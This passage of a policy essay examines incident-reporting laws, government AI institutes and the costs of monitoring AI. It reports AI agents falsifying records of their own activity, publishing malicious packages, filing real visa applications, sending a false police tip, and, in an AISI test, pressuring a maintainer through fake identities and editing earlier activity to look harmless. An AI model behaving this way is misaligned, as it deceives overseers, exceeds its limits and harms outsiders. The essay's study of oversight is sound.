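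The four triggers help explain why. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the triggers for theft and for loss of control. The damage was not known to be near $1 billion. The remaining trigger is deception. Some agents falsified the records of their own activity, and the exception for tests might not have applied because the test was of hacking, not deception. But the behavior also had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

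New York's shorter deadline would make no difference to an event outside the definition. Its rule about reasonable belief would also make no difference, because OpenAI knew what had happened and the uncertainty was over whether the event met the definition.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) shows that its duty to do so was not clear-cut. The only part of the EU's definition of a serious incident that might fit was serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches. So does the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the Code, but neither document binds the courts.

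It was also unclear which models the Act covers. It applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal one. But some of the agents ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way. Herbosch considers the use of that model the more natural ground for a report. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it didn't have to tell the AI Office anything.

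In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of them malicious. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, but said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

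The European rules therefore led to one report that California's did not, but partly because OpenAI chose to interpret them broadly. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### Federal demands

No federal law requires AI companies in general to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. Merken and Scarcella explain that duties written for other purposes may happen to apply. A company listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. But a company that finds alarming behavior in a test may not have to report it to anyone.

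The White House began pressing for disclosure of AI incidents in October 2026, after an episode described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process.

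Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromising the controls its operator set. An incident counts whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly meet this definition.

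Requiring immediate disclosure does little if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. California's 15-day deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly can miss an incident for months and still report on time.

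Congress is considering stronger duties. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. A separate discussion draft in the House would create a federal reporting duty but also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed that draft, the state duties in the table might be suspended before anyone could learn how well they work.

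### Proposed repairs and near misses

GovAI recommends seven changes to the American and European rules. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Three would help establish what happened, through independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and rules about what data developers must keep. The sixth is a trial of a "safe harbor" that protects companies that report early and candidly. The last would require developers to plan and carry out repairs, and would share the lessons with the whole industry.

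An executive order has told California's agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI wants the definition to list events that anyone can recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. Its proposal would also require developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The state could also compel records and testimony, which would raise the chance of exposure in the calculation above.

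Candor may be harder to legislate. Hoefer notes that a report explaining exactly what went wrong, and when engineers knew, is also useful to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. The Commission tries to reduce companies' fear of this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A safe harbor would go further, but if it were too generous, a company could escape the consequences of carelessness by promptly admitting it.

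*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on reporting systems in nine other industries, counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm. This is the proposal most relevant to gradual loss of control. A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed, and near misses are usually more common than accidents, so an overseer may be able to see a trend in them.

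The trend would be hard to interpret, though, because people can report only the near misses they notice, so reports would also fall if people paid less attention. Suppose that permit officers in Harbor County, the imaginary office whose staff still read the files, catch 40 wrong AI decisions a month before they go out and report each as a near miss. A year later, they report five a month. The AI system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading. Lake County's officers would have fewer near misses on record from the start, because they catch very little.

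### Neither harm nor disobedience

Even the repaired rules would not cover most of what happens in the imaginary city whose caseworkers stopped checking their AI system. The city does not train AI models, so it owes no report under any of the state laws. The company that sold the system may not train frontier models either. Nobody has died, and no model has attacked anything. The federal definition of a control incident does not require harm, but it does require an action that nobody instructed, and the city's AI system is doing what officials bought it to do.

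More reports of financial harm would not help much. A fee change that takes $20 a year from each of ten million people costs them $200 million a year, well below California's threshold. Even a loss ten times as large would not count, because the damage has to come from a single incident in which a model helped create a weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

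The EU definition is slightly broader because it includes violations of fundamental rights. If the city's system refused benefits to people because of their ethnicity, that might count as a serious incident. But a resident who has only lost influence over the council still has no specific event to cite.

These limits are reasonable in laws meant to prevent catastrophes. If the definition of an incident included a caseworker approving a file without reading it, the authorities would receive millions of reports and have no time for the ones about cyberattacks. Tracking a slow loss of influence requires regular counts, which incident reports cannot provide.

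The laws also focus on the companies that build AI, while much of the loss of control would occur in the organizations that use it. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing AI risks in general is as important in the industries that apply AI as it is for frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize New York's law for basing coverage largely on the resources used to train a model. They would base it instead on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also want reports from everyone in the chain between developer and user, because once anyone can download a model, its developer can't see what it does.

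### Reports when nothing has gone wrong

One provision of SB 53 already resembles a patrol because it requires regular reports whether or not there has been an incident. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This includes the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Delegation to AI is probably growing fastest inside these companies.

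The Institute for Law & AI points out that the duty to summarize "any" assessments covers only those a developer decides to make, so a company can tell the state less by examining itself less thoroughly. The Institute would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk and on the automation of AI research. A quarterly report could have shown the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research while it was happening, although the proposal doesn't specifically require that figure.

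A duty to report AI's effects on jobs would apply to employers as well as developers. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled jobs is important because employers can shrink their staff without layoffs. If 100 of an insurer's 1,000 claims handlers retired or left for other jobs each year and none were replaced, the staff would halve in five years.

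It is hard to establish whether an employer cut jobs "because of AI". An employer worried about its reputation can blame a weak economy, while one that wants to impress investors can say AI caused cuts it would have made anyway. An overseer could check some of these claims by comparing firms that bought similar software, but the reason for a job cut is often unclear even to the managers who made it.

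Layoffs are also a late sign that workers have lost influence, because an employer may be able to replace them years before it actually does. The insurer's remaining 500 claims handlers would not appear in the report because they still have jobs, but their threat to strike would no longer worry anyone.

Companies' data on how people use their models can show delegation earlier. Anthropic already publishes some, but when publication is voluntary, a company can choose which figures to release and stop when they become embarrassing. Unless companies use the same categories, nobody can add their figures together. If one company counts a finished contract as one task and another counts each of its 30 clauses as a task, the second will seem to have 30 times as much legal work.

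A legal duty to report could set the categories and the dates, but it would still leave out human review because AI companies can't see it. The government would have to ask their customers about that. A useful system might therefore have two short reports, one from AI companies about the work their systems do and one from a sample of customers about who checks that work.

Some information is available without any duty to report. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied 177,000 tools that let AI agents do things like browse the web or control a computer. According to Matias and Zhang's summary of the findings, about half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments, most of those could take actions as well as read information, and many were designed for finance and business. A government could repeat the count every few months, without asking any company's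 permission, to see whether agents are moving into new kinds of work.

Downloads don't measure how many decisions companies delegate to AI, however. One bank might download a payment tool, try it once and delete it, while another uses the same tool to approve 10,000 loans a day. Overseers can best use the count to choose which industries to examine next. The count also omits tools that companies build for themselves and never publish, which may be the ones that handle their most important decisions.

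Governments can most easily demand reports from their own offices. California law already requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. This comes close to a usage report, and it could serve as the list from which to draw a random sample. But the inventory covers state agencies, not cities, and a list of systems does not show whether anyone still checks their decisions. It would need a few more columns, such as how many decisions each system made and how many a person changed.

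### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Companies can reasonably object to detailed reports because a rival that knew how much of a developer's research was done by AI, or how the developer divided its computing power, could learn which methods worked. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what they removed, justify it as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Officials must show the summaries about internal use only to staff who need to see them.

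Outsiders can't check reports that are kept secret. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that California has no authority to share the internal-use summaries with other governments, and proposes allowing this under equivalent protections. Narayan suggests that New York could send its reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Bank regulators have long handled commercially sensitive information, so confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing to report to the government than for refusing to publish.

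A common compromise is to publish only industry totals. That works well for thousands of law firms but badly for a handful of frontier developers. If there were only two developers and the government published their combined spending on automated research, each could subtract its own spending to learn the other's. With three, each would learn the sum of the other two. Broad ranges would protect them better. For example, the government could report that AI leads between a quarter and a half of research at most large developers. But a range that wide might not change for a year even if the true figure were rising, so the government would need to see the exact numbers itself.

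Users' privacy is a more serious problem. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a government that could read those conversations would gain a great deal of power over them. Reporting meant to protect people's influence over the state would then reduce it. However, a usage report needs only counts, such as how many benefit decisions an AI system made in a month, and the company or office can produce these without passing on anyone's words. Companies still have to classify the conversations, increasingly with AI, so users have to trust them not to misuse what they find.

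Counts can also identify people. If an office has three caseworkers and reports that two of them approved every AI recommendation, their manager can probably guess which two. If a count shows that one resident of a small town asked a chatbot about bankruptcy, neighbors can probably guess who it was. An overseer can withhold any number below, say, 20, or publish figures only for large areas.

It can also add a random number between −10 and 10 to each count before publishing it. This hardly changes a count of 12,400, but a published count of 7 could correspond to a true count anywhere from 0 to 17. The random numbers mostly cancel out when many counts are added together. If 100 counties each report about 12,400 decisions, the error in the total of 1.24 million would typically be around 60.

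This protection weakens if the overseer publishes too often. If a small office's real count stays about the same all year, someone can average its 52 weekly figures, each with a new random number added, and get close to the real count. Yearly figures reveal less, but an overseer who relied on them could miss a rapid change.

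## Government AI institutes and the limits of state capacity

Laws can require companies to submit reports, but a government also needs people who can check, understand and respond to them. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build this ability themselves. They argued that AI kept surprising officials, who consulted experts occasionally but did not collect regular figures on AI the way they do on inflation or traffic.

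Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition as an example. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that several companies' software performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. The next year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously rather than through occasional audits. They also suggested tracking how much each industry spends on AI and where AI performs economically important tasks. This tracking would come close to police-patrol monitoring for gradual loss of control.

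"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" (2021) would have limited officials to information that any customer could get. That now looks too narrow, because some of the fastest delegation to AI happens inside AI companies, with models that nobody can buy. The paper also predicted that if governments didn't do the measuring, companies would pay for measurements that suited their interests. Five years later, the most detailed figures on automated AI research come from Anthropic, where co-author Jack Clark worked when the paper appeared, and Anthropic decides which of them to publish.

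### What the institutes do

Governments have since built much of what this proposal recommended for testing AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that launched it, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in its foreword. The American equivalent is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

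| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main work** | Testing models and researching their risks | Testing models for national security risks and writing guidance | Enforcing the law on general-purpose models |
| **Yearly budget** | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| **Access to unreleased models** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal powers cover models on the EU market |
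| **Its own power to stop a release** | None | None | Can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the EU's AI Office to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine their developers.

AISI has done the most to measure AI repeatedly and in public. It publishes a report on trends in frontier AI and tracks how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. It found that two recent open models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

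The government hired a director for CAISSI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems. ABC News reports that the White House has asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The center still publishes work on methods, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for comment in November.

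A bill to establish the center in law would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

American intelligence agencies do some testing separately. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It asks participating developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. The National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

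### Testing models and tracking human influence

The institutes mostly test whether models have dangerous abilities. For example, CAISSI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they had classed as potentially dangerous.

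Governments can use those results to judge whether AI might help a novice make a chemical weapon, but not to learn what happened to a permit office after it bought an AI system. In the earlier example, Lake County's officers sign a model's decisions without reading them, but that model could still do well on every safety test. The danger comes from how the office uses the model, so an overseer has to examine the office.

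None of the three institutes is responsible for tracking human influence across society. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center's remit also includes assessing AI adoption, but only of foreign AI, as part of tracking international competition. The AI Office has a broader mandate because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". But the Act gives the office powers over companies that supply models, and these don't extend to, for example, a council that has stopped amending its budget.

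AISI comes closest. Its "Human Influence" research mostly concerns AI's influence on people. AISI has tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, and studied how chatbots persuade. Some of its other work measures reliance on AI, such as its count of tools for AI agents. According to Wikiwand's *AI Security Institute*, it found that nearly 10 percent of people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Repeating that survey would produce one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues wanted.

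Members of Parliament already turn to AISI with questions about society. In September 2026, a committee investigating AI and the future of the workforce complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. One slow reply is weak evidence, but an institute that spends its time testing models may have little time left for questions about jobs.

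Older public bodies could do much of the work instead:

- **Statistical offices** know how to draw a random sample of firms and keep the answers confidential. They could ask insurers how many of their last 100 claims a person decided. But they mostly rely on what firms tell them, and a firm whose managers sign everything unread may sincerely report that people decide.
- **Audit offices** can look at the files. The Government Accountability Office could plant errors in a federal benefits office's caseload and count how many the staff catch. It mainly audits government, though, and can only recommend changes. Its 2013 warning about the veterans' hospitals led to little until the deaths made the news.
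- **Sector regulators** understand what the firms they supervise do. British ministers have already asked financial regulators about AI, and Breeden and Woods (2026), in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*, replied for the Bank of England. A bank supervisor can ask who approves loans, but may see no reason to worry about software that nobody at the bank understands if the loans keep being repaid.

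Statistical offices, auditors and regulators could divide the work, with AISI or CAISI designing the tests. Somebody would also have to combine the results, because if a statistical office sees a small change in insurance, an auditor sees one in benefits and a regulator sees one in banking, each may reasonably treat its own finding as minor.

### When AISI's test agents attacked real people

Even testing models, the task the institutes know best, can go badly wrong. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes the test. Agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out what a capable attacker could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched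 off the developers' filters against misuse.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35 runs, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

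The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security staff noticed the problem when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

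Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they were mainly trying to complete the task. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that they couldn't complete it within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs too. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

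The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It found the problem itself and published an often unflattering account. Anthropic, by comparison, took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the police. The incident is more worrying for what it shows about prevention. AISI is probably among the most skilled public bodies in this field, but the malicious code failed because an outsider read it carefully. A benefits department or a county auditor would have far less expertise in testing AI systems.

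### Pay, access and speed

The objection that states lack capacity combines several problems. Some of them matter much more for testing frontier models than for tracking human influence.

Pay is one limit on what government AI institutes can do. The equity that one OpenAI researcher put at risk in 2024 was worth almost a fifth of CAISSI's yearly budget. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, a $10 million budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Obernolte's bill also caps the number of technical experts the center can hire. AISI has far more money and tries to compete by running itself "like a startup in the government", but it still recruits from the same small group of people as the companies.

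A survey of permit offices would need only a few people with technical skills, to design the planted errors and work out how the vendor's system records changes. The inspectors mainly need to understand permits, and governments already employ people who do.

AISI also depends on voluntary access, because it cannot require a company to hand over a model. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (cited in AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). In September the head of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough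 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Legislation could fix this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. Prime Minister Andy Burnham suggested something similar on November 30, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Besides testing models, resident examiners could see how much research a company had handed to AI and whether its staff could explain the results, which would make comprehension audits much easier.

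Governments don't need a company's permission to inspect their own offices, so access is less of an obstacle there. Software vendors may refuse to explain their products, but a public body can require that information in the purchase contract.

Legal powers would not solve the problem of speed. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) gave AISI's view on November 29 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In a passage that Burnham read to Parliament, the two directors warned that, unless something changes, AI may improve faster than people can learn to supervise it. They called this belief highly uncertain. They also wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful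 systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). In December, AISI reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor.

The letter warns about people's ability to control AI systems, which is narrower than their influence over institutions. Institutions usually change more slowly than models, because a city has to buy the software, connect it to its records and retrain its staff. A yearly survey may be frequent enough to track those changes. But once 200 cities use the same product, a vendor can change how all of them make decisions with a single update. A monitor would need to learn of major updates when they happen and test some of the affected offices soon afterward.

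### Thin local enforcement

The United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school districts and other special districts. Many are tiny, but they make some of the decisions that matter most to residents, and AISI and CAISI have no inspectors in any of them.

How serious the limits of state capacity are depends on whether the aim is to learn about a problem or to correct it everywhere. If an inspector needs half an hour to establish whether an officer read a file, checking 65 decisions in each of 100 offices would take 3,250 hours, or about two inspectors working for a year. If officers leave 20 percent of files unread at the start, comparing two such surveys could reliably detect a rise of about four percentage points in that share. Giving all 90,000 local governments the same inspection every year would take about 1,800 inspectors.

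A small national team could therefore discover that officers were reading fewer files, if local governments had to let it in, but it could not make each office start reading them again. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has the same problem, but it can use complaints and the threat of penalties to influence workplaces it never visits. Residents are unlikely to complain about unread files, and there may be no rule to enforce.

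The national government could still act on a survey's results without visiting every town. It could, for example, make federal grants depend on regular tests with planted errors, or require vendors to show how often officers open a file before signing it. Both measures would help only if elected officials wanted local staff to remain in charge. If the software saves money and nobody is complaining, those officials may prefer to change nothing.

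### Using AI to monitor AI

Inspectors are in short supply, but they can use AI too, as AISI already does. After the July incident, its staff combined automated scans of the agents' records with expert reading. AISI has since released Transect, which it says helps people follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the record.

Using an AI model to choose which files inspectors read could greatly increase the number of cases they find. Suppose a million permit decisions include 2,000 issued after an officer tried and failed to stop them. Inspectors who read 5,000 random files would find about ten of these. If an AI model read all million files and flagged 5,000, of which 1,500 were real cases, inspectors who read the flagged files would find 150 times as many.

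Inspectors will also find it hard to tell what the model missed. The remaining 500 cases are scattered among the 995,000 files it did not flag, and reading another 5,000 of those would turn up two or three. A better check is to plant 100 known cases before the model starts. If it flags 75 of them, the inspectors can estimate that it catches about three-quarters of all cases, as long as the planted cases are no easier to spot than real ones.

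This could hand the monitoring to AI as well. Inspectors who trust the flags may stop reading other files, and after a few years nobody in the inspectorate may remember how to look for problems without the software. The agency would then be like Lake County's permit office, where a person signed conclusions that no person had reached. Its reports might also look reassuring for a long time if the screening model missed a new kind of problem.

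People can use AI for the search and still decide what counts as a problem, read enough of the files to form their own judgment, and change the system when they disagree with it. An outside auditor could use the same methods that distinguish Harbor County from Lake County to test whether they do, including planting errors and having inspectors work by hand for a few days a year. These drills would slow the inspectors down, so a small agency with a growing backlog will be tempted to skip them.

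The inspectorate also has to choose which AI model to use. If it used Claude to examine how Anthropic's customers use Claude, a flaw in the model might affect both the decisions being inspected and the inspection. It could instead run an open model on its own computers, where no company could alter or withdraw it. On AISI's figures, such a model would be several months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, and perhaps at others. This lag would hardly matter for reading permit files, but it could matter a great deal for examining the work of a frontier developer's newest agents.

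## The cost of monitoring and the case for waiting

Routine inspection of AI use takes public money and the time of the organizations inspected. The fifth premise of the argument for patrols is that this burden is smaller than the expected harm from noticing a loss of control later. Critics of early AI regulation give several reasons to wait. Most of these critics are arguing against bans, licenses and compulsory audits, so their reasons count against some kinds of monitoring much more than others.

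### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends "permissionless innovation", under which people are free to build and sell new things and the law intervenes when one of them does harm. His *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which the law presumes a new use of AI is harmful until its maker proves it safe. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer makes an exception for technology that poses a concrete, near-term threat.

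In testimony to the 2025 House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer argued that states can already deal with real harms from AI under general laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination. People can use these laws after a system fails, so nobody has to guess beforehand which systems will. In the imaginary city, the woman whose rent support the AI system wrongly stopped can appeal or sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the vendor a reason to fix the system.

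Her neighbor, who has lost only influence, has nothing to sue over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they acknowledge that liability has limits. It is often unclear who caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Gradual loss of control is especially hard for courts to handle because many people contribute to it, often without breaking any rule, and a vote that no longer matters has no market price.

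Critics also worry that early rules will aim at the wrong targets. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking. Even supporters of oversight have trouble with definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still haven't settled which incidents count.

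A survey can include the wrong questions too, but that mistake is easier to correct than a bad rule. A statistical office can drop a useless question the following year, whereas companies may have built their products around a rule by the time a legislature repeals it.

The burden on small firms is another reason to wait. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the yearly cost of California's new privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules at nearly $16,000 for a small business. That would be about 3 percent of revenue for a coffee shop that takes in $500,000 a year, but a negligible share for a company that takes in $20 billion. But the figure covers much more than AI, and the state laws on frontier developers don't apply to coffee shops.

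Random sampling would put little burden on most firms. If a statistical office surveyed 10,000 of America's roughly six million employers each year, a typical small firm could expect to hear from it once every 600 years.

Finally, inspection of AI use could become state surveillance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that strict controls on AI could permanently expand the government's power over what people build, publish and research. They recall that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. The US government later tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

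This objection is strongest against monitoring of private individuals, and weaker against an auditor who plants errors in a permit office's files to check on officials. Usage reports can be limited to counts, but a government that can demand counts may later demand more.

### What reporting and restrictions cost

Official estimates suggest that a single report is cheap. In the working document behind its 2025 proposals to simplify digital law, the European Commission put the cost of reporting a cyber incident at €440, or about 12 hours of work at the wage it assumed. It assumed that the rules cover 160,000 organizations averaging 1.18 incidents a year each, so reporting every incident would cost €83 million a year.

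In 2024, however, the EU's database received only 1,340 reports, which would have cost about €590,000 in total. The two figures come from different assumptions, but the Commission acknowledges that organizations report too few incidents. Incident reporting may therefore look cheap partly because organizations underreport.

The Commission said that no reliable cost figures existed for the AI Act because most of its rules had not yet taken effect. Its original impact assessment put the theoretical maximum cost at around €10,000 for a company that supplies high-risk AI and already follows standard business procedures. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission has since conceded that several of its early estimates may be too low.

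Some American estimates of compliance costs come from chatbots. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, looked at official estimates for California's privacy rules and for a federal rule on reporting by AI developers. For a longer version of the study, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed. Their estimates were much higher than the official ones. Rinehart later gave a milder summary in AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, writing that the chatbots often came close to the official figures but estimated higher costs in later years.

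*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) uses four chatbots to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The bill's definitions were so broad that a state agency warned they might cover Excel workbooks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| **€440 per report** | Telling EU authorities about a cyber incident | Commission's assumptions about staff time and pay |
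| **Up to about €10,000 per company** | The AI Act's high-risk rules | Commission's forecast before the law passed |
| **$2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years** | AB 1018's duties for automated decision systems | Rinehart's questions to four chatbots |
| **Nearly $16,000 per small business per year** | California's privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules together | Figure cited by a business lobby |

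A chatbot's estimate depends on how the researcher describes the firm and the law, and it cannot replace a survey of firms that have complied. Official forecasts may understate the cost, because the body that proposes a law has a reason to make it look cheap. None of these figures measures the cost of a patrol like the one in the permit offices, where inspectors would do much of the work themselves.

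Restrictions can be far more burdensome than reporting requirements. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares California's SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and incident reports, with SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, required audits and created a regulatory board.

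In a hypothetical example, a developer assigns two employees to each quarterly report for a month. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the reports cost under $200,000 a year. But if a regulator delays a model for 90 days, and the model would have earned $10 million a day, the company loses $900 million in revenue and its customers lose whatever they would have gained from the model in that time.

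Cheap rules also do less. Stanford Law School argues that California's law only requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, and that disclosure alone does not adequately address catastrophic risk. Police-patrol monitoring alone does not adequately address that risk either.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The most detailed rules in the AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Developers of these systems must keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but that July the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

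The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the postponement. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs, because companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. The European Parliament's summary of the text it adopted (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

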